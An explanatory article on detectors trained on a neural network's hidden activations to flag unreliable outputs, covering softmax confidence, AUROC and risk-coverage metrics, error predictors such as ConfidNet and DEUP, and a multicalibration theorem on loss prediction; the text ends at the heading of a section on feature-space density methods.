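# Detectors trained on a neural network's hidden activations to judge when its output can be trusted

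## What a detector on hidden activations is and what it is asked to predict

A detector on hidden activations is a model that reads the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, and returns a score for how far the output can be trusted. A hospital could, for instance, let a diagnostic network handle the cases with good scores and send the rest to a doctor. The idea of rejecting unreliable outputs is older than deep learning. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed pattern recognisers with a "reject option" and worked out how errors trade off against rejections. Neural networks made the problem more pressing because they often give wrong answers with high probability.

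### The base network and the detector

A network trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs can only return "cat" or "dog", even when a user gives it a photograph of an airplane. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network may do so with high confidence if the airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs, even if it looks nothing like either animal.

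The cat-dog classifier is the base network, the network whose reliability is in question. It is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list on. The first list holds the pixels, and the last holds one number per class, called a logit. The lists in between are the hidden activations, or features. If a layer produces 512 activations, they can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, called that layer's feature space. Training tends to gather images of cats in one part of this space and images of dogs in another.

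The network's layers up to and including the second-last compute features *h* = *e*(*x*) from an input *x*, and the final layer turns *h* into logits. A detector is a function *g* that takes *h* and returns a single number, *s* = *g*(*h*). *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) adds a typical detector to an image classifier with 11 million parameters, whose second-last layer produces 512 features and whose last layer reduces them to ten logits. The classifier stays frozen, so adding a detector changes none of its answers. The detector reads the 512 features because they may hold information about reliability that the ten logits have lost. An error predictor learns to use the features from examples of the base network's right and wrong answers, whereas a novelty detector learns only what the activations of familiar inputs look like.

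Some authors call the detector a second-order network, a phrase from cognitive science. In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) wanted to model how a system could know about its own knowledge. They trained one small network to recognise digits and fed its 100 hidden units to a second network with two outputs, a high wager and a low one. The second network learned to bet high when the first was right. Early in training it mostly bet low, which was sound while the first network got most digits wrong. Its bets were no better than chance when the first network was right half the time. Cleeremans and colleagues also suggested that an observing network could judge whether an input produces a familiar pattern of activation, which would help in judging performance.

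### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Familiarity is a less reliable guide to performance than it seems. A detector's score might estimate whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the right answer is uncertain, or whether the network will be wrong. The airplane photograph makes these easy to confuse because it is unfamiliar and the network is bound to get it wrong, as "airplane" is not among the possible answers. Yet the right answer is not uncertain, since anyone looking at the photograph could tell what it shows.

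*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the distinction between detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. It defines a network's scope as the set of inputs on which the network's answer is correct. The in-distribution domain is the set of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and all other inputs are OOD. Changing the network's weights changes its scope but not the in-distribution domain. A perfect error detector therefore has to be specific to one network, while a perfect OOD detector does not.

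A network can be right on an unfamiliar input. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images already look odd at the first step, but a detector that rejected all of them would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. It is also unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution (OOD). Networks often get familiar inputs wrong, too. The same classifier misclassifies an unaltered test photograph of a frog, and Gogulapati's classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 familiar test images.

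An input's unfamiliarity is also different from the classifier's uncertainty about it. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, show objects from several classes at once, so more than one label would be defensible. Li, Lu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet are much less certain about these photographs than about others, even though they come from the distribution the classifiers were trained on. They also found that the classifier's uncertainty about pictures of striped textures, which do not belong to ImageNet, was indistinguishable from its uncertainty about familiar images.

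Uncertainty is different from error. A network that always predicts heads on a coin toss will be right half the time, even though every toss is completely uncertain, and no detector could tell in advance which predictions will be correct. The frog picture is the opposite case, because its answer is settled but the network still gets it wrong.

Mixing up these targets has affected how researchers test detectors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, separate a "failure label", which records whether the classifier was wrong, from an "outlier label", which records whether the input came from outside the training distribution. They criticize most work on OOD detection for setting out to catch failures but measuring success against the outlier label. This matters because the two labels often disagree in practice.

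### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers commonly split uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data and remains however much training data is added. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would settle only the second. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that has seen 100 dogs and a single cat. It will do badly on cats, and more photographs of cats would fix this.

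One popular way to put numbers on the split is to train several networks on the same task and compare their predictions. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction, where entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of the separate predictions, and the epistemic part is whatever remains:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks

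If two networks both give cat and dog 50% each, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives cat 100% and the other gives dog 100%, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty does not measure how unfamiliar an input is. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, training would determine a cat-and-dog classifier's weights, and its epistemic uncertainty would shrink to nothing for every input, even a photograph of an airplane, which would still be unlike the training data. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and call the field's use of the two terms incoherent. They note that different papers define epistemic uncertainty through density, information or variance, which are different quantities, and that the literature draws misleading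 links from uncertainty to accuracy and to distance from the training data. The two terms still seem useful for deciding whether to collect more data, but they are a poor guide to what a given detector will catch.

### Softmax confidence

The cheapest score needs no second model at all. A classifier turns its logits *z* into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

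*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax confidence is the largest of the probabilities that the softmax function assigns to a network's classes. With two classes, it depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The probabilities must add up to one across the network's classes, so a network with only the classes cat and dog cannot assign any probability to "neither". If it labels an airplane a dog with 99% confidence, that means only that the evidence it extracted strongly favours dog over cat.

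In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many inflated confidence scores to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax function. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about a large family of networks, those built on the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying an input by a larger and larger factor makes the network's confidence approach 100%, for inputs in almost every direction. This happens because the network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and inside each one the logits are a linear function of the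 input plus a constant. The scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to the factor. The theorem does not directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be scaled up indefinitely, so it explains the airplane only by analogy.

### Scoring the detector: AUROC

Confidence scores that are all too high can still be useful if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

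When a detector's high scores mean "probably wrong" and errors are the positive cases, AUROC measures how often an error scores higher than a correct answer, across all pairs of the two. For example, a detector might give three errors the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers the scores 0.5 and 0.2. The error scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except the error at 0.4 with the correct answer at 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

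Accuracy is a worse measure than AUROC, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate on a network that is right 95% of the time. But AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each error it catches. AUROC also does not supply a threshold for raising an alarm. It is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a positive case, because the same detector can have very different AUROCs for errors and for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

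Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well softmax confidence detects errors and unfamiliar inputs, and their results became the baseline for later detectors. For errors, the AUROC was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100. For telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, it was 0.95. The weakest result was an AUROC of 0.61, for telling newspaper words from blog words using the confidence of a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence in wrong answers was 80%, so confidence was misleading as a probability even where it ranked the answers well.

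Ten years later, the softmax confidence baseline is still hard to beat on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, Gogulapati measured an AUROC of 0.923 for detecting errors with softmax confidence, against 0.822 with a simple distance in the 512-dimensional feature space. This result comes from one training run on one dataset, and the test included no unfamiliar images.

### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

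Selective prediction turns a detector's score into a decision. The system gives the network's answer only when the score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the detector works, also lowers the risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

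The five cases above are enough to draw one. The system accepts the least suspicious case first and then loosens its threshold step by step:

| Highest score accepted | Coverage | Errors among accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |

The area under this curve, the AURC, is the average of the last column, about 0.39, and lower is better. Even a perfect detector could not bring it to zero, because full coverage includes the network's three errors. The lowest possible AURC here is 0.29, which a detector would reach by ranking both correct answers first. Geifman and colleagues (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, which is 0.10 here and measures the part of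 the AURC that comes from the detector's ranking mistakes.

Jaeger and colleagues prefer a measure that includes the network's accuracy. Some methods retrain the base network, and one that made the network less accurate could raise the AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect, whereas the AURC would reflect the extra errors.

The AURC has a quirk, though. An error with a very trustworthy score enters the average at nearly every threshold, and it weighs most where few other cases dilute it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, a 2026 paper that applies the measure to language models, writes the area as a weighted sum of errors, which makes the imbalance easy to see. With five cases, an error in first place counts more than eleven times as much as an error in last place. Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification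 Systems*, regard this as excessive. They divide the accepted errors by all cases instead of by the accepted ones, and the resulting area depends only on the AUROC and the network's accuracy *a*:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *a* · (1 − *a*) + ½ (1 − *a*)²

For the five cases, with an accuracy of 0.4, this comes to 0.22, where random scores would give 0.30.

These calculations all assume that each input has a right answer the network could have given. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) extends selective risk to test sets that also contain OOD inputs by counting every accepted OOD input as an error. For the cat-dog classifier, accepting an airplane counts as much as accepting a dog labeled a cat. Rejecting the airplane doesn't lower coverage, because the paper computes coverage over the in-distribution inputs alone.

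## Detectors trained on the base network's own errors

An error predictor learns from the base network's past answers, each marked right or wrong. Its designers don't need a theory of what makes an input difficult, because these examples show where the network failed. Image classifiers are the simplest case, since their answers can be checked against labels. The approach is also used for language models, where such detectors are often called correctness probes, and for robot policies, where a detector called SAFE learns from successful and failed runs.

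### The training recipe

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train the base network, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it has never trained on, and save its hidden activations *h* for each one.
3. Compare its answers with the labels, and record *r* = 1 for a wrong answer and *r* = 0 for a right one.
4. Train a second model *g* to predict *r* from *h*.

The last step typically trains the detector to minimize the average of (*g*(*h*) − *r*)² or a related penalty called cross-entropy. With either penalty, the best score for a set of inputs with identical activations is the fraction that the network gets wrong, so if it gets 30% of them wrong, the detector should return 0.3. In practice no two photographs produce identical activations, so the detector has to generalize from similar ones.

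The base network's weights stay frozen because further training would change both its activations and its errors. The detector would then be matching new activations against an old record of errors.

A detector of this kind can change how a network's answers are ranked by confidence, because it can give different scores to two images with the same softmax confidence if their activations differ. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that most calibration methods adjust confidence values to match observed accuracy but largely preserve the ranking. A system that answers only the 80% of cases it ranks highest will therefore answer nearly the same cases after calibration.

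Held-out data matter because networks make far fewer errors on examples they were trained on. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-100 classifier that was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones. A detector trained on those training images would see about 4 errors per 100 answers, compared with 34 per 100 on new images, so it would greatly overestimate how often the classifier is right on new images. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, warn that a detector trained this way will generally underestimate uncertainty.

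The base network cannot learn from held-out data, and that data may contain few errors. At 90% accuracy, 10,000 held-out images yield only about 1,000 errors. Lahlou and colleagues get around the shortage with a scheme modelled on cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, train a temporary network on all parts but one, and record its errors on the remaining part. Repeating this with different splits gives a large record of errors without any extra data.

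However, the scheme is awkward for detectors that take raw activations as input. Two networks trained separately arrange their features differently, so the 37th activation in one does not correspond to the 37th in the other. Lahlou and colleagues mostly give their detector summary quantities, such as a density estimate, which mean roughly the same thing for every network.

### Probes at every layer of an image classifier

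Chen, Navrátil and colleagues ran an early test of the method on CIFAR-10 in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2019). They split the 50,000 training images into 30,000 for the base network, 10,000 for the detector and 10,000 for tuning, and used the standard 10,000 test images for the final measurements. The base network, a common type of deep image classifier called a ResNet, classified 90.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.5% for the same model trained on all 50,000 images.

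Their detector has two stages. In the first, a linear probe at each of 17 layers predicts the image's class from that layer's activations *x*ᵢ alone:

*ŷ*ᵢ = softmax(*W*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)

*W*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are weights that the probe learns while the base network stays frozen. Each probe outputs ten probabilities, one per class, so the 17 probes produce 170 numbers for each image. In the second stage, another classifier takes these numbers and predicts whether the base network's answer is right. For example, if the network answers "horse" but the probes at several earlier layers assign the highest probability to "deer", the second stage can learn to give the network's answer a lower score.

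Chen and colleagues tried logistic regression and gradient boosting for the second stage. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For comparison, they trained both models on the network's ten final probabilities alone. They called these detectors "blackbox" because the detectors had no access to the hidden layers.

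They ran the experiment once with the original labels and once with noisy ones. In the noisy version, both the base network and the detector learned from data in which a random 30% of the labels were wrong, and the base network's test accuracy fell to 77.4%. The test labels stayed clean. Chen and colleagues also repeated each test with CIFAR-100 images mixed in. None of these belong to the ten classes, so every answer to them is an error. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was:

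| Detector | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Clean labels, CIFAR-100 mixed in | Noisy labels, CIFAR-100 mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Final outputs, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Final outputs, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Probes, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

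With clean labels, the hidden layers added nothing, as the best probe detector only tied with softmax confidence. The logistic regression on probes did worse, and Chen and colleagues looked for the reason but could not find it. With noisy labels, the best probe detector reached 0.88, compared with 0.74 for softmax confidence. A detector trained on the final outputs alone reached 0.80, so slightly less than half of the improvement came from training a detector on the network's errors, and the rest came from the hidden layers.

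It may seem odd that the detector worked so well with noisy labels, since its own record of right and wrong answers was full of mistakes. If *q* is the chance that the network is right on some kind of image, the chance that the record marks it right is

0.7*q* + (1 − *q*)/30 = 1/30 + ⅔*q*

The first term covers right answers whose label survived. The second covers wrong answers that match a corrupted label, which has a one-in-nine chance of being any particular wrong class. If the network is right 77% of the time, about 45% of its answers are recorded as wrong, and about half of those are right. The recorded chance still rises steadily with *q*, so a detector that learns it will rank the images in the correct order. This relies on the noise being random. Human labellers tend to make mistakes on images that are hard to tell apart, and a detector might learn those mistakes as if they were the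 network's.

Chen and colleagues also measured which of the 170 numbers the gradient boosting used most. With clean labels, it relied mainly on the last layer, especially the probabilities of the top two classes. With noisy labels, it hardly used the last layer and relied on layers 12 to 16 instead. They conjecture that the last layer absorbs most of the label noise and that the layers before it are more robust.

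The difference is large enough to matter in use. In the noisy version, they set each detector's threshold to accept 70% of the network's right answers. Of all the accepted answers, 95% were right with the probes and 87% with softmax confidence. When they mixed in the CIFAR-100 images without changing the thresholds, these figures fell to about 71% and 54%. The probes still did better, but a user who expected 95% of the accepted answers to be right would have trusted them far too much.

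### ConfidNet, loss prediction and DEUP

Later error predictors changed both the target and the inputs. Corbière and colleagues trained their detector, ConfidNet, to predict the probability that the network gave to the true class, instead of whether the network's answer was right. If a network gives cat 60% and dog 40% for a photograph of a dog, its softmax confidence is 60% but ConfidNet's target is 40%. When the answer is right, the two are equal. A target above one half means the answer was right, because no other class could have a larger probability. With *K* classes, a target below 1/*K* means the answer was wrong, because some other class must have a larger probability. Targets in between can belong to either right or wrong answers, although Corbière and colleagues found little overlap between the two groups in practice.

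The true class of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates the target from the activations. It passes the second-to-last layer's features through five more layers, which are trained to minimize the squared error between the estimate and the target. In a second round of training, it also adjusts a separate copy of the base network's earlier layers, so the original network's answers don't change.

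ConfidNet raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.915 with softmax confidence to 0.921 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. The gains look bigger on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how many flagged answers are really errors. That area rose from 45% to 50% on CIFAR-10, and from 38% to 57% for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training ConfidNet on right-or-wrong targets instead of graded ones gave 48% on CIFAR-10, so the graded targets seem to help a little when errors are scarce. The improvements are modest for the larger networks, and softmax confidence performed about as well as ConfidNet when Jaeger and colleagues compared many methods across datasets.

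ConfidNet is also an exception to the rule about held-out data, because it is trained on the base network's own training images. Corbière and colleagues tried training it on a held-out tenth of the data instead. The area under the precision-recall curve dropped from 57% to 33% for the small digit network and by one point on CIFAR-10. Held-out images helped only on CIFAR-100, by 0.2 points. They attribute the drops to a shortage of errors, since an accurate network makes too few on a small held-out set for the detector to learn much. CIFAR-100 also had the largest gap between the network's training and held-out accuracy. The rule therefore looks more like a trade-off between using representative data and having enough errors. ConfidNet's graded target probably makes it easier to use the training images, since it carries some information even when every answer is right.

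*Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) uses a detector to choose the unlabelled images most worth paying people to label. The detector is a small module that reads several layers of the base network and predicts its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Because every neural network has a loss, the module also works for tasks that offer no softmax confidence, such as locating a person's joints in a photograph.

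The module trains at the same time as the base network and on the same images. Losses shrink as training goes on, so a module that aimed for their exact values would mostly track the overall scale. Yoo and Kweon tried this and got poor results. They then switched to pairs of images. If image *i* has a larger loss than image *j*, and the module predicts *l̂*ᵢ and *l̂*ⱼ, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − (*l̂*ᵢ − *l̂*ⱼ))

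The penalty is zero once the prediction for the harder image is larger by at least 1, so the module only has to get the order right. After training, it correctly ordered 91% of pairs of CIFAR-10 test images, about 75% of pairs in the joint-locating task, and about 70% in a task of finding and naming objects. In the joint-locating task, its predictions correlated at 0.68 with the true loss, compared with 0.45 for the entropy of the network's output.

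A CIFAR-10 classifier reached 91.0% accuracy when the module was used to choose which images to label, compared with 90.6% using entropy and 87.6% using random selection. The module was therefore barely better than entropy in classification, where the network already supplies a decent uncertainty score. Lahlou and colleagues object that the module learns to predict errors on training images, whereas choosing new images requires predicting errors on images the network has not trained on.

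Their own method, DEUP (short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), uses errors on data that the network has not trained on. It also tries to isolate epistemic uncertainty. DEUP trains an error predictor *e*(*x*) for the whole expected loss and then subtracts an estimate *a*(*x*) of the aleatoric part:

*u*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) − *a*(*x*)

Suppose a network gives heads a 50% chance on a fair coin, and its loss is the squared difference between 0.5 and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). The expected loss is 0.25, all of it aleatoric, so *u* is zero. Estimating *a*(*x*) usually takes several independent labels for the same input, which few datasets have. Without them, Lahlou and colleagues set *a*(*x*) to zero, so the score also includes the noise.

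This definition captures shared mistakes that disagreement between networks misses. If five networks make the same systematic mistake, they agree with each other, so a measure based on disagreement gives low epistemic uncertainty even though the mistake appears in the recorded errors.

DEUP's error predictor can also take as input the variance among several models' predictions and a density estimate, which indicates how common similar inputs are in the training data. The predictor can learn from the base network's past errors how much unfamiliarity increases that network's error, so it can use novelty as one piece of evidence without counting every unfamiliar input as an error.

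### The network's own estimate of its loss

In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) show when an error predictor should be able to improve on the base network's output, for networks that answer yes-or-no questions. Such a network outputs a probability *p* that the answer is yes. The label *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the simplest loss to consider is the squared loss, (*y* − *p*)².

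The network's output already implies an estimate of this loss. If *p* were the true probability, the label would be yes with probability *p*, and the average loss would be

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Gollakota and colleagues call this the self-entropy predictor. It requires no training and serves the same purpose as softmax confidence in a classifier. Its value is 0.09 when *p* = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* = 0.5.

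A loss predictor is an error predictor whose target is the loss. Its advantage is the amount by which its average squared error is lower than that of the self-estimate. Gollakota and colleagues rank loss predictors by the information they receive:

- **Prediction-only** loss predictors receive only the output *p*.
- **Input-aware** ones also receive the input.
- **Representation-aware** ones receive a further description of the input. This can be internal, such as the base network's hidden activations, or external, such as the features of another network or a doctor's notes.

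Most of the detectors in this section use internal representations. The base network computes these from the input, so they add no new information. A sufficiently powerful detector could compute them itself, but a small one benefits greatly from receiving them already computed. External representations can add information that the input lacks. For example, a hospital using an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere might have its patients' medical histories, which the classifier never received.

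### Multicalibration

A network is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the answer is yes in 90% of the cases where it outputs 0.9. A network can be calibrated overall but not for particular groups. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a medical predictor that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that the network be calibrated within every group in a large collection.

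Gollakota and colleagues use a slightly more general definition, with weights in place of groups. Let *C* be a collection of functions *c* that each assign a weight between −1 and 1 to every case, using whatever information the detector receives. The multicalibration error is

max over *c* in *C* of | E[(*y* − *p*) · *c*] |

where E stands for the average over all cases. If *c* is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the average measures how far the network's probabilities are off in that group, multiplied by the group's share of all cases.

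For example, suppose a network outputs 0.9 for everyone in two equally large groups. In group A the answer is always yes, and in group B it is yes 80% of the time. The network is calibrated overall, because the answer is yes in 90% of all cases. Its self-estimate of the loss is 0.09 for both groups, but the true average losses differ:

- Group A: (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01
- Group B: 0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.17

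The self-estimate of 0.09 is right on average, since it lies halfway between 0.01 and 0.17, but it is off by 0.08 in each group. A detector that receives only the output 0.9 cannot do better. A detector that can tell the groups apart can predict 0.01 and 0.17, which gives it an advantage of 0.08² = 0.0064.

The main theorem shows that this is the only way to win. The proof rests on an identity. For the squared loss, the amount by which the self-estimate misses the actual loss is

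(*y* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

Call this miss *m*, and let δ be the correction that a detector adds to the self-estimate. The detector's advantage is then

E[*m*²] − E[(*m* − δ)²] = 2E[*m*δ] − E[δ²]

The last term can only lower the advantage, so E[*m*δ] is at least half the advantage. E[*m*δ] is the average of (*y* − *p*) times the weight δ(1 − 2*p*), which is the quantity in the definition of multicalibration error. The detector's corrections therefore identify cases in which the network's probabilities are wrong. In the example, δ is −0.08 in group A and +0.08 in group B. The factor 1 − 2*p* is −0.8, so the weight is +0.064 in group A, where the network's probability is too low, and −0.064 in group B, where it is too high.

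The reverse also holds. If some weight of this form reveals a multicalibration error of size β, adding β times the matching correction to the self-estimate produces a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². Putting the two directions together gives

½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage)

where the advantage on the right is the largest in a slightly wider family of detectors, which includes blends with the self-estimate. The equivalence holds at each level of information. A prediction-only detector can win only if ordinary calibration fails, and a detector that reads hidden activations can win only if the network is miscalibrated for some pattern in those activations.

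Whatever an error predictor has found could also improve the base network. In the example, the network should output 1.0 for group A and 0.8 for group B. That would lower its average loss from 0.09 to 0.08 and make its self-estimate correct in both groups. Gollakota and colleagues apply this argument to classifiers trained with a loss-prediction module alongside the main output, such as Yoo and Kweon's. At the end of training, either the module offers little advantage over the network's self-estimate or the main output is not as good as it could be. The module might still help during training by identifying inputs the network handles poorly. It is also useful in tasks such as outlining objects in images, where the network may have no self-estimate to compare it with.

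Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two tables of bank data, one about credit default and one about marketing. They trained six kinds of base model and four kinds of loss predictor, and measured calibration in 13 groups of customers for one dataset and 15 for the other, defined by features such as occupation and education. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the base model was worse calibrated in its worst group. Logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks were already well calibrated and left almost no room for improvement. The loss predictors received only the input and the output, so the experiment supports the general claim but does not test predictors that use hidden activations.

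### The blind spot at 0.5

The factor 1 − 2*p* is zero when *p* = 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no, so its self-estimate is exactly right however bad its probabilities are. Even if it outputs 0.5 both for a group in which the answer is always yes and for one in which it is always no, no loss predictor can improve on the self-estimate. The self-estimate is also close to the average loss when *p* is near 0.5. If the network outputs 0.6 for two groups with true rates of 0.7 and 0.5, its probabilities are off by 0.1, as in the earlier example, but the average losses differ from the self-estimate by only 0.02 instead of 0.08.

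The blind spot occurs at any output where the loss does not depend on the label. That output can differ between loss functions, so Gollakota and colleagues suggest trying several when using loss prediction to look for calibration failures. A detector trained on records of whether each answer was right or wrong does not have this problem, because the label always determines whether an answer was right. This is a reason to prefer these simpler records for a network that outputs close to 0.5 on many inputs.

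### Clean and noisy labels in light of the theory

The theory could explain Chen and colleagues' results, though they did not measure multicalibration. With clean labels, the probes only matched softmax confidence, which suggests that images with the same confidence had similar error rates whatever their activations. The network would then have been close to multicalibrated with respect to any pattern in the activations that the probes could detect.

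Rabanser and Papernot's experiments support this reading. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training data and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the ResNet's errors from its 512 features. They measured the error predictor's advantage from the first epoch (one pass through the training data) onwards. It stayed close to zero on CIFAR-10, grew considerably on CIFAR-100, and grew even more on a dataset with 196 models of car. The advantage still grew after they recalibrated the confidence scores, so the error predictor did more than correct general overconfidence. When they replaced the single network with an ensemble of five, the advantage stayed near zero on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues may therefore have found a tie partly because CIFAR-10 is an easy dataset. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report a similar pattern for a novelty score,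 which added more to softmax confidence where softmax ranked errors worse.

When trained on noisy labels, the base network probably learned some of the wrong ones, which would distort its final probabilities more for some images than for others. If the earlier layers kept better information about the true class, images with the same confidence but different activations would have had different error rates. Such a difference is a multicalibration failure, and by the theorem a suitable detector can exploit it. The shift in importance from the last layer to layers 12 to 16 fits this explanation.

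But the probes also had the advantage of learning to name classes from 10,000 images that the base network had never trained on, so together they amounted to a second classifier with fresh data. Some of the improvement may have come just from having a second classifier. If so, it would make sense to use the probes to correct the network's answers as well as to flag them, which Chen and colleagues did not try.

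The experiment also doesn't fully match the theorem. The theorem concerns the squared error of loss estimates for yes-or-no questions, while Chen and colleagues measured how well scores rank the answers of a ten-class network. A detector that corrects overconfidence without changing the ranking can have an advantage in the theorem's sense but the same AUROC. Chen and colleagues also trained their noisy detector on corrupted labels and tested it on clean ones, whereas the theorem assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

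### Inputs that the record does not cover

Both the recipe and the theorem require labelled examples from the distribution in which the network will operate, and this requirement is the main weakness of error predictors in general. For example, a record of a cat-dog classifier's errors contains only cats and dogs. An airplane may produce activations unlike any in the record, and the detector's score then depends on how the detector happens to extrapolate. If the detector is a small ReLU network, the theorem of Hein and colleagues can also apply to it, and far from the recorded cases it may assign a probability near 1 that a wrong answer is right.

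Rabanser and Papernot measured how far selective classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking when the data change less drastically. The gap grew as they applied stronger blur, noise and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, and also when the test images in a cancer-detection task came from a different hospital. They did not test error predictors in this experiment, but one trained on the first hospital's images would have no examples of the mistakes the network makes at the second.

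Chen and colleagues' test with CIFAR-100 images is somewhat encouraging, since their detector had not been trained on such images and its AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84 with noisy labels. With clean labels, however, its AUROC and that of softmax confidence both fell from 0.91 to 0.89. CIFAR-100 is also a fairly easy test, because its images have the same size and style as those in CIFAR-10.

Lahlou and colleagues included errors on unfamiliar inputs in the error predictor's training data. They split CIFAR-10 by class, trained temporary networks on some of the classes, and recorded the networks' errors on the remaining classes. The error predictor received a density estimate and a variance estimate, so it could learn how errors become more common as inputs become less familiar. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers, which it had never encountered. Its scores had a rank correlation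 of 0.43 with the network's actual loss, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble of networks. Both had an AUROC of 0.93 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The improvement in predicting the loss is small, and it depends on how well the left-out classes represent the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later.

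## Distance and density in feature space

To build a novelty detector, designers run the frozen base network on its training data, save the hidden activations and fit a model of where they lie. The detector then scores a new input by how poorly its activations fit that model. Fitting requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs and no record of the network's errors, so the training data is suitable even if the network gets all of it right. The detector could flag an airplane image given to a cat-dog classifier even if nobody had planned for airplanes, as long as the airplane's activations differ from those of cats and dogs.

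### The Gaussian method

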